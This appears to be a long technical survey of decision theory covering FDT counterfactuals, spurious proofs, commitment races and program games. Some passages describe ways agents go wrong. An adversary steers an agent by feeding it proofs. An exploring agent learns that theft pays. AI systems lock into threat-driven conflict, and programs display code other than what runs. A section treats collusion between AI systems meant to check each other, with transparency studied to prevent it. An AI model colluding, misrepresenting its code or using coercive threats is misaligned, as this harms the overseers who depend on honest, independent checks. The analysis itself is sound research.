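An algorithm's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048. If FDT returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, the supposition that it returns "both boxes" is false in the same way as a wrong sum. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossible. In classical logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so everything follows from a falsehood.

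Schwarz compares this with the proof that there is no largest prime, in which mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. An FDT agent who reasons this way can derive that the opaque box would have been empty if her algorithm had returned "both boxes". She can also derive that it would have held a million dollars, or a round square.

The difficulty remains when the agent uses probabilities. A Bayesian agent gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so if she knows her own source code, she is certain of her act. Jeffrey's formula then gives no value to any other act. An FDT agent revises her probabilities differently, but Schwarz doubts that the results are still probabilities. She presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing that her algorithm returns "both boxes". But basic arithmetic entails that it returns "one box",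 and a coherent agent is certain of whatever follows from her certainties.

Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another. Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT returns A in the first problem may still assume that it returns B′ in the second. If she may not, she could choose an act in one problem because of what a different act would bring her in another.

He suggests that she suppose something possible instead, namely that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. That seems to be enough when a predictor has studied her. But FDT is also supposed to make her cooperate with a twin whose programmer arrived at the same algorithm independently. It is less clear that the supposition covers this case, because she could have been a different kind of agent while the twin stayed the same.

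Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterfactuals about one's own algorithm the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent only has to work out how a prediction would change, which may be easier. But the comparison understates the agent's difficulty, because she may have just calculated what her algorithm returns, whereas mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true.

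Yudkowsky and Soares also considered having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different function. This brings the problem back, because the predictor is predicting the function she really uses. For the prediction to match her act, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her real function as if it behaved like the new one. They wanted an operator that revises an agent's probabilities to fit any logical sentence, true or false, but they could not define one, so they made the graph an input to the theory.

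### Five dollars or ten

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, shows how badly an agent can go wrong here. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and cares only about money. The world is a short program that pays 10 if the agent takes 10 and 5 if it takes 5. The agent knows this program and its own code, and follows this rule:

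The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes 5. Otherwise, it takes 10.

This looks safe because taking 10 pays more. But let S be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof that the search can find. The agent finds it and takes 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
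2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take 10, so the second half is also true, because its "if" clause is false.
4. S is therefore true if it is provable, and the agent can prove this much from the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes 5.

The proof is called spurious, though every step is valid. The agent can also prove, from the world's program, that it gets 10 if it takes 10. This doesn't contradict S, because together the two statements imply only that the agent won't take 10, which is true. So thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake.

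The proof is self-fulfilling, like the one that makes two FairBots cooperate, but here it costs the agent 5 dollars. DIMCID defects against everyone because of a similar mistake.

People don't have this trouble. A woman who knows she will take the 10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the 5. Her prediction is absurd, but it does her no harm because it concerns the worse option. The agent's absurd prediction is about the better option, so the agent never takes that option and never finds out that the prediction is wrong. In a comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, one reader blames the use of a logical "if" where the agent needs a counterfactual "if". That correctly identifies what goes wrong in step 3, but the counterfactual "if" still has to be defined.

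### Repairing the search

The rule above is lopsided, because finding a proof can only lead the agent to take 5. Under a fairer rule, the agent would accept any proof that gives a payoff for both acts, and would check short proofs first. In this simple world, the shortest proof derives the payoffs directly from the world's program, so the agent takes 10. But a spurious proof relies mainly on the agent's own rule, so it doesn't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If a programmer replaces the world's program with a longer one that provably does the same thing, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

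In a better search order, the agent first looks for a proof that some act brings 10, the best outcome, and considers 5 only if it finds none. If it found a proof that taking 5 brings 10, it would take 5 and get 5, so the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound proof system has no such proofs, and the agent takes 10.

This agent still does badly when it can't prove that the best outcome is available. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world that pays 5 for one act. For the other act, call it act 1, it pays 10 if Peano Arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Almost everyone believes that PA is consistent, so act 1 seems to be worth 10. Suppose the agent chooses act 1 only if PA proves that it brings 10. Then PA proves that act 1 brings 0:

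1. Suppose the agent takes act 1. PA must then have proved that act 1 brings 10.
2. PA can also confirm that the agent takes act 1, so it proves that the agent gets 10.
3. The agent gets 10 from act 1 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is therefore inconsistent, and act 1 brings 0.

The agent settles for 5. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that proof length might distinguish the real consequences of a false supposition from spurious ones. The post argues that we should trust our intuition that the payoff of 0 is not a real consequence of act 1, even though there is a proof that act 1 implies it.

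Another repair is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent proves that it won't take some act, it immediately takes that act. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof of S, combined with the easy proof about the world, would show that the agent won't take 10. Under the chicken rule, the agent would then take 10, so its proof system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore can't prove S.

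*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes how an adversary could exploit this weakness. If an agent does whatever it has proved it will do, then by Löb's theorem there is a proof that it will take any given action, and an adversary can choose the agent's behaviour by giving it the corresponding proof. To avoid this, the agent has to be willing to act against the proof.

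But the chicken rule covers only proofs. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number only when it is about to choose it, so brain scans of the agent picturing 5 show that it will choose 5. It is then just as hard to say what would happen if the agent chose 10, even though nobody has proved anything about its code.

Some researchers have changed the logic that the agent reasons with. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. These logics assume "if I know P, then P" for every P, and Löb's theorem then lets the agent derive every P. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this. An agent that uses one of them can't take step 5 in the five-and-ten argument. But if the "if" in step 3 is the classical one, that step would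 still hold, and anything would still follow from the assumption that the agent takes an act it doesn't in fact take.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about what machines will output, including machines that consult the oracle. A machine could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then do the opposite of the answer. Either fixed answer would be wrong, so the only consistent solution is for the oracle to randomise its answer so that the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time. An agent can then have consistent beliefs about a world that includes itself, but those beliefs cover only what it will do, not what would follow if it did something else.

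### Learning what other acts would bring

An agent that is unsure what it will do can at least condition on each of its acts. But being unsure because its hardware could fail doesn't help much. If the agent is 95% sure that it faces a five-and-ten problem, it can still find the spurious proof for that case. And if it would take the other bill only after a fault in its circuits, then conditioning on taking that bill makes it expect whatever else goes wrong when circuits fail, as the EDT agent does in the Cosmic Ray Problem.

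Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that an agent has not yet proved or refuted, including statements about the agent's own output. It works like a market in which simple programs trade shares in statements. A share pays 1 if its statement turns out to be true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. Prices must move so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

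*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same problem. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, and a trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes 10. If the bet moves the price far enough, the agent takes 5. The bet is then called off because the agent didn't take 10, so the trader loses no money and can place the same bet in the next round.

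The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes each act with some small probability ε. When it happens to take 10, it gets 10 and the trader loses money for being wrong, so the agent gradually learns what the act is worth. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

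Exploration can also mislead an agent whose behaviour others predict, because it shows what an act earns when nobody has foreseen it. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. Suppose the job is worth 50 and stealing the goods would add 20. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may hire it anyway. It then gets 70 when it steals, and learns that stealing is worth more than honesty. But if it made stealing its normal behaviour, the interviewer would turn it away and it would get nothing.

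*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) develops a theory of learning for choices themselves and does not require agents to randomise. Its agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem and generally agree with EDT. According to the paper, decision theorists have produced no formal account of how to assign the conditional probabilities that Newcomb-like problems require. These agents need a series of similar choices to learn from, so the theory offers little guidance to someone who receives a single blackmail letter.

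### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian approach starts from a different problem. A Bayesian agent can rely on what it learns only if the true world is among its hypotheses. But none of its hypotheses can fully describe a world that contains the agent itself and predictors as complicated as it is, because such a world is too large. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore uses hypotheses that leave some questions open, and ranks its options by how they would do in the worst case a hypothesis allows.

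In an example from Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a bet pays 100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and the urn holds balls of two colours in a mix nobody knows. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour would pay up to 50. An agent that is sure only that the probability of red is at least 0.3 would pay up to 30.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent of this type. A Bayesian agent discards the branches that an observation rules out, but this agent keeps the value of those branches and adds it as a fixed sum.

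In counterfactual mugging, an agent that updates in this way pays after it sees tails, as an updateless agent would, provided it models the reward on heads as depending on its policy. It pays because, before rescaling, it still values paying at 4,950 dollars and refusing at 0.

The agent compares whole policies and allows for environments whose rewards depend on the policy. Aryal and colleagues report that it finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. The worst-case rule favours one box if, for example, the agent knows only that the predictor is right between 60% and 99% of the time. The lowest expected payoff is then $600,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. An EDT agent would also take one box, so this result doesn't distinguish the approach from EDT.

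Their tests cover only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, and the programmers supply a model of the type of environment the agent is in. This model specifies how the reward depends on the policy, just as the FDT agent's graph specifies the arrow to the prediction. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the mathematics by bounding how much agents with such imprecise beliefs can lose while they learn.

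### When do two systems run the same algorithm?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says that without an account of its counterfactuals, FDT is less a new decision theory than "a promissory note". When he tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he gets a world with different laws of nature and perhaps no atoms. An agent who imagined her algorithm's other outputs this way would judge them all worthless.

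MacAskill also argues that no physical fact determines which algorithm a system is running. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign wherever the first shows none, and vice versa. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator computes a sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, both run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. He concludes that which algorithm the foreign calculator runs depends on how we choose to read the displays. Whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm would then be equally arbitrary, and so would FDT's advice.

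A defender can reply that FDT doesn't need the answer in this case. On either reading, both displays would have been different if the sum had been different, which is all subjunctive dependence requires. Likewise, a predictor who simulates the agent has to use the result somehow. If she fills the box whenever the simulation ends in a certain state, her procedure determines which reading matters.

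MacAskill's broader point is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical system runs an algorithm if its states can be matched with the algorithm's steps, and a complicated system allows many matchings. Part of the American economy might happen to match the FDT algorithm. An agent who imagined the algorithm giving a different output would then have to imagine a different economy too, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice. We could count only simple matchings, but we would then have to decide how simple they must be.

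A related objection, from MacAskill, is that a tiny physical change can flip FDT's advice. Suppose some physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking case, makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in the box. An FDT agent treats this as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to switch to one box if a person instead examines the condition and puts the money in by hand, and he asks why that difference should matter. Defenders could refuse to switch, since someone who only checks for a lesion isn't modelling the agent's decision, any more than a predictor who goes by eye colour is. But MacAskill can then make the condition more elaborate step by step until it amounts to a predictor, and FDT's advice must flip at one of those steps.

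The flip would be less troubling if dependence came in degrees. *Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that an agent fully controls what her exact copies do and has less control over rougher models of her, but leaves open how this would work. Let *d* be the probability that the box is full if her algorithm returns "one box" minus the probability that it is full if her algorithm returns "both boxes". With the usual prizes, she should take one box if *d* is above 0.001. The recommendation still flips at that point, but the two acts are worth almost the same just above and below it, as in EDT when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. This answer requires *d* to have a definite value, and nobody has defined it for systems that only partly resemble the agent.

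### Whether CDT is better off

Topper argues that every decision theory needs impossible suppositions. A good decision procedure is deterministic, so in any given problem it can return only one act. To identify that act as best, it has to evaluate what would happen if it returned a different one.

A causal theorist can answer that she only supposes that her hand reaches for both boxes. A misfiring nerve could cause that even if her algorithm returned "one box", so no mathematical truth has to change. Yudkowsky and Soares object that she may then have to imagine a perfect predictor making a mistake, as in XOR Blackmail.

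CDT has a separate difficulty if the laws of nature are deterministic, because a different act would then have required either a break in the laws or a different past, all the way back to the beginning of the universe. Schwarz's *Posts on: Decision Theory* describes a woman who has strong evidence for a statement that gives the true laws and the exact initial state of the universe. She can affirm or deny it, and she wants to speak the truth, so clearly she should affirm it. But suppose the laws and the initial state together entail that she affirms it. If she had denied it, the statement would have been false, so her denial would have been true. If acts are judged by what would have happened, then, denying the statement is as good as affirming it.

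Causal theorists have worked on such problems for decades without agreeing. Schwarz discusses a 2023 theory by Gallow, on which a different act would have changed neither the laws nor the initial state, but is not convinced. He is generally happy with CDT but worries about exactly how to spell it out. But determinism causes no difficulty for Pearl's "do" operation, which sets the act without specifying how the laws of nature could bring it about. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Pearl even thinks defining counterfactuals requires determinism.

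FDT and causal decision theory therefore both rely on unexplained counterfactuals, but FDT has the harder problem. A causal theorist supposes logically possible events, so her probabilities can stay coherent, and her difficulties are worst in unusual cases about the laws of nature. FDT's difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, the case people most often use to motivate it. Experimenters can also set a physical variable and watch what changes, but nobody can make a function return something other than its actual output.

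### Using FDT with a graph that somebody supplies

Once an FDT agent has a graph, the mathematics is the same as in CDT and gives a clear verdict. In textbook cases, the reader draws the graph from the story, adding an arrow because the author says that the predictor simulates the agent. *Embedded Agency* points out that anyone who writes a problem with a gap where different agents can go has already solved most of it. An agent inside the world has to find the gap for herself. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out the structure of subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. No accepted method does this yet.

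How much this matters depends on the payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, the agent should take one box if *d* is above 0.001, so a modeller who can't tell whether *d* is 0.1 or 0.9 can still advise her to do so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *d* is how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if the agent's algorithm returns "cooperate" than if it returns "defect". With the payoffs used here, the agent should cooperate only if *d* is above 0.5, so the same uncertainty leaves the modeller unable to advise her. Two copies of one file are an easy case, because *d* is close to 1, but for two programs by different programmers who read the same textbooks, *d* might be anywhere between 0 and 1.

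Programs that read each other's code sometimes don't need the graph. Barasz and colleagues describe provability as "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning" in such games. FairBot, for instance, never has to evaluate what would happen if it returned a different move.

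## What happens when both sides commit, or the code is only partly visible

FairBot relies on being able to read all of its opponent's code. It also relies on the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it loses nothing by defecting against an opponent who would defect anyway. In other games, refusing to give in hurts the agent who refuses, and both sides may have bound themselves to refuse before they meet. Opponents may also see only part of each other's code, or see code that differs from what will run.

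### A race to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell lists the row driver's payoff first.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Driver goes straight | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver who sees that the other can no longer turn gets 1 by swerving and 0 by crashing, so she swerves under both CDT and EDT. The first driver to throw her steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other therefore gets 5.

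In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes what happens when both sides understand this. The agents he calls consequentialists choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their options came about. He considers them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation is at stake. Each therefore wants to commit as early as possible.

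Suppose each driver can either commit to going straight before she learns anything about the other, or wait and look. If both wait, they agree to swerve and get 3 each. If only one commits, the other finds out and swerves. Let *c* be the probability that the other driver commits early.

Committing: 5(1 − *c*)

Waiting: 3(1 − *c*) + *c* = 3 − 2*c*

Committing is better than waiting if *c*, the probability that the other driver commits, is below two thirds. If each driver thinks the other is 50% likely to commit, each expects 2.5 from committing and 2 from waiting. So both commit and crash, and each gets 0 when both could have had 3 by waiting. The race to commit has the same payoffs as Chicken but takes place one step earlier.

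Assuming that two waiting drivers reach an agreement may overstate the value of waiting. If they can't agree and each goes straight with probability two thirds, which is the equilibrium without commitments, each gets only 1.67 on average. Committing is then better than waiting for any *c* below 77%.

Committing "early" here means committing before learning much about the other agent, and has little to do with clock time. A commitment an agent has not yet discovered can't influence her, so she gains by staying ignorant until she has made her own. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it soon, before they have thought much about what they are committing to.

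Functional decision theory (FDT) avoids the crash when the other driver is an exact copy. The same output then controls both cars, so an FDT agent compares a payoff of 3 if both swerve with 0 if both go straight, and she swerves. If the other driver has a different design, their outputs are separate. The FDT agent then goes straight if she thinks he has probably predicted that she will and will give way, but he may have made the same estimate about her.

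In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve, after a little thought about game theory, to punish anyone who bullies them, but they disagree slightly about what counts as bullying. One allows demands up to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other allows demands up to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could have got. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

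For example, suppose two agents divide 10 units, and the second has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 6.67 and the second 3.33, in proportion to the most each could get, which is 10 and 5. If the first agent has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, they demand 6.67 and 5, which add up to more than 10. If the commitments are reversed, they demand 5 and 3.33, and the deal goes through with 1.67 left over.

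Kokotajlo argues that even agents that capable may not see the danger, because the pressure to commit acts on them before they have had time to become wise about it. He also answers the objection that people seldom fight ruinous battles over threats. A program, he says, can bind itself just by altering its code, its threats can be easier to believe than a person's, and some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. He is not certain that the problem is a big one. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

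### Conditional commitments

An agent can submit a program that swerves if it can prove that the opponent swerves against it, and otherwise goes straight. This lets her avoid both committing unconditionally to going straight and yielding to an opponent who does. The program is FairBot with the moves renamed, so by Löb's theorem, two such programs both swerve.

Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, punishing the other program here lowers the punisher's own payoff. Against a program that always goes straight, the conditional program crashes and gets 0, when it could have had 1 by swerving. The threat is still useful if people choose their programs with it in mind. Suppose a share *v* of programs are conditional and the rest always swerve. A program that always goes straight then gets 5(1 − *v*) on average, while a conditional program gets 3, so always going straight is the worse choice once *v*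 is above 40%. But if an opponent committed without considering conditional programs, the owner of one takes the loss from the crash and gains nothing from the threat, like the blackmail victim whose letter has already arrived.

The punishment can be milder than a certain crash. If a program swerves with probability *w* against an opponent that always goes straight, the opponent averages 5*w* and the program averages *w*. At *w* = 0.55, the opponent averages 2.75, less than the 3 it would have got by swerving, and the program averages 0.55. This makes bullying unprofitable and reduces the damage when two sides clash by mistake.

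None of this settles what counts as a fair demand. Kokotajlo's two AI systems had both made conditional commitments and went to war because their conditions didn't match.

### Waiting to learn more

Two agents who learned more about bargaining and about each other before fixing their policies would make fewer such mistakes. Kokotajlo compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Both do better if they keep passing for a while, but each would like to be the one who stops first. Similarly, both agents benefit if they learn more before committing, but each has an incentive to commit sooner.

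A rule that delays when commitments take effect would give both sides time to compare and withdraw them. The rule would also have to specify who withdraws. Otherwise, each side could hold out until the last moment, hoping the other gives way, and the race to commit would start again at the end of the delay.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, originally proposed that instead of waiting, an agent should not simulate the other side until it has committed, so that it can't be influenced by what the other side would do. The author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now claims only that the method could keep a slight overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. In the Chicken example, two drivers who both refuse to look until they have committed crash unless their commitments are modest enough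 to leave room for each other.

An agent might try to learn general facts, such as which divisions other agents usually find fair, without learning anything about the particular opponent. This would have helped the pair who disagreed about bargaining solutions. But the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, because what others usually accept depends partly on what they have already committed to.

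### Making a clash less costly

Another approach reduces the harm done by the race to commit without trying to stop the race. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call a change safe if it is a Pareto improvement however the players' representatives would have played the original game.

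Suppose two owners send representatives to play Chicken and have no idea how they will play. The owners agree beforehand to replace the crash with a light collision worth 0.5 to each of them, but tell the representatives to keep treating it as if it were worth 0, the same as a crash, so they make the same moves as before. Three of the four outcomes are unchanged, and the fourth is better for both owners. If a crash would have happened 20% of the time, each owner gains 0.1 on average, without having to agree on who should give way.

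The instruction to the representatives is essential. If a representative took into account that the collision was softer, committing early would be worth 5 − 4.5*c* instead of 5 − 5*c*, and would beat waiting whenever *c* was below 80% instead of 67%. There would be more collisions, and the owners could end up worse off than with the real crash.

DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, apply the idea to players who submit programs. Each program has a default way of playing and a procedure for renegotiating. If the defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome and both programs can renegotiate, they switch to an outcome that both players prefer. Under certain conditions on the players' beliefs, every player prefers to submit a program that can renegotiate, and each can be sure of at least the lowest payoff she gets in any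 efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. In this game of Chicken that payoff is 1, so each driver gets at least 1 instead of the 0 from a crash. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation doesn't guarantee more than this, so the drivers still have to settle who gets the 5.

### Which equilibrium the programs play

Program equilibrium doesn't determine the outcome either. A driver in Chicken can guarantee at least 1 by swerving, so by Tennenholtz's folk theorem the programs can sustain payoffs of 3 each, payoffs of 5 and 1, and many in between. Neither owner gains by switching programs in any of these equilibria, so that condition doesn't determine which pair of programs to submit.

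That matters, for example, when two drivers in a game of Chicken use copy-matching programs. One driver writes a program in which she goes straight and he swerves if the two texts match, and both go straight if they don't. He writes the same program with the roles exchanged. Either text would be an equilibrium if both drivers submitted it, but the texts differ, so both go straight and get 0. The drivers now face the same game of Chicken when they choose their programs.

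In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the owners' interests conflict less, because mutual cooperation is attractive to both. Duclaux and colleagues listed the equilibria for a library of eight programs, including DUPOC, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. The equilibria fall into three groups. Both players always cooperate and get 2 in the first group, and always defect and get 0 in the second. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which each player picks at random among three programs, both cooperate 11 times in 18, and each averages 1.5. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DUPOC at least one time in nine.

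Simulations of replicator dynamics, in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the average, tested which group a population would reach. Every population that started from a random mix ended up cooperating fully. With a library of ten programs, the figure was 97.5%. These results give a reason to expect cooperation when many programs compete over a long period and successful ones spread. They are less useful to two owners who must each choose one program today, and they don't cover games like Chicken, where the owners want different equilibria.

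### Is the code shown the code that runs?

All of these results assume that each program receives the opponent's true text and that a computer then runs exactly that text. The rules of the game guarantee this in Tennenholtz's model. Outside it, an owner could publish FairBot and run something else, or edit his program after publishing it.

Modest doubt about displayed code is tolerable. Suppose an opponent displays FairBot but runs it only with probability *v*, and otherwise runs a program that defects. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, a program that cooperates gets 2*v* on average and one that defects gets 1, so cooperating is better if *v* is above 50%. In Chicken, a driver who doubts a displayed commitment to go straight should still swerve unless she thinks the chance that the other driver will swerve is above one third. A doubtful commitment can therefore work where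 a doubtful promise would not.

Even when the source code is accurate, a reader may not be able to tell what the program will do. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from arbitrary code whether a program has a given non-trivial behaviour. A commenter on Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) therefore suggested that entrants supply proofs of claims about their own programs, which the tournament's computer would check. The burden would then fall on the person who wrote the code, who can write it so that the claims are provable. Lean could check the proofs, as it does for Duclaux and colleagues' theorems. But a checked proof doesn't guarantee that the owner will run that code or leave it unedited. For that, the players need a third party who runs the programs, or hardware that nobody can alter, and they have to trust it, as Schelling's house buyer had to trust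 the person who held his bet.

Testing a program without reading it has a similar weakness. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if a player sees only a program's behavior on a set of test inputs, the program's owner can make it behave differently on all other inputs without being detected. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game.

### Seeing part of the opponent

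Duclaux and colleagues turn this into a general model of partial transparency. Instead of the opponent's text, each program receives a belief, which is a list of the programs the opponent might have submitted with a probability for each. A fixed rule called a transparency map determines this belief from the program the opponent actually submitted. Transparency maps range from one that identifies the program exactly, as in an ordinary program game, to one that reveals nothing because it produces the same belief whatever the opponent submits.

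They say that a player has undetectable deviations if she can always change her move without changing how she looks to her opponent. More exactly, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive, and any move, there must be another program that makes that move on receiving that belief and gives the opponent the same belief about her as the original program does. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs are exactly the corresponding Nash equilibria of the original game.

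The proof is short:

1. Take any such program equilibrium, and call the players' moves in it *a* and *b*.
2. Let *x* be player 1's best move against *b*. She can switch to a program that looks the same and plays *x*.
3. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *b*.
4. Because the programs were in equilibrium, the switch can't have gained player 1 anything. Her move *a* was therefore already a best reply to *b*.
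5. The same holds for player 2, so *a* and *b* are an equilibrium of the original game.

Players can reproduce any equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore their input and make the equilibrium moves.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is then the only such outcome. In Chicken, mutual swerving drops out, leaving the two lopsided outcomes, which reward whoever commits first. How much code is visible matters less than whether the hidden part can change the move. An opponent who can read 999 lines out of 1,000 has learned nothing useful if the hidden line can override the rest.

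The condition is strict because it must hold for every program and every move. If some programs have no look-alike that defects, the theorem doesn't apply, and cooperation may survive. To find out how much visibility cooperation needs, Duclaux and colleagues simulated their eight programs at 101 levels of transparency, from 0 to 1. The level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removes. One family of maps confuses programs that behave alike against most opponents, and another confuses programs with similar code.

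Each program also has a caution level α, which was set to nine values between 0 and 1. The program cooperates if it assigns a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them. For example, a cautious version of DUPOC with α = 0.8 cooperates when it is 85% sure that its opponent is another DUPOC. If the opponent in fact always defects, the cautious version gets the worst payoff, which the original DUPOC never does.

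Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With maps based on behaviour and α at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was possible.

| Caution level | Maps based on behaviour | Maps based on code |
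|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below these thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they kept cycling. Programs that require certainty cooperate only under full transparency, but those that accept some uncertainty can cooperate with surprisingly little.

The exact numbers are specific to this library of eight programs. Some outcomes also depend on whether a program can prove within its limit that another's search has failed, which is the open question that affects PrudentBot. The figures above assume that it can't. If it can, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but no single threshold separates cooperation from defection. Duclaux and colleagues have AI oversight in mind, where cooperation between two systems that are supposed to check each other would be collusion. A designer of such systems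 would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Mennen ran a tournament on LessWrong for programs written in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other, with access to its opponent's source code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with a particular program that always cooperates. An opponent can pass that test and still defect against the sample entry.

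The top three of the 21 entries scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored the opponent's code and moved at random, and the winner defected about 80% of the time.

That result depended heavily on luck. Three entries behaved identically, cooperating with everyone, but scored 24, 26 and 28. One reader ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores.

| Entry | Original score | Average of 100 runs |
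|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy (original winner) | 39 | 35.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT (originally third) | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 (originally second) | 38 | 32.0 |

The programs that came out ahead in the longer test read their opponents' code, but not in order to cooperate. Quinn's program cooperated with opponents that always cooperate. Against all others, it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that an opponent trying to simulate it might run out of time. Selbram's program copied the opponent's move after an extra check on the opponent's code. Selbram had expected it to meet many similar programs and cooperate with them, but in the original tournament it defected every time.

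Several entrants had trouble getting their programs to work. One entrant's program, a variant of PrudentBot, crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code. Another program defected against itself and cooperated with a program that always defects, which its entrant noticed before submitting it. The scoring also discouraged cooperation. A commenter objected that a prize for the highest total makes the game winner-take-all, so a player can gain by lowering someone else's score.

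The tournament is therefore weak evidence about what good programs would do. But it shows that a program's success depends on what others submit, and that entrants who planned for sophisticated opponents did badly when many opponents were simple or random.

### Language models that write the programs

Language models have since made it much easier to produce such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84% of the time with every name in the code scrambled. All the models did worse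 on strategies that randomise.

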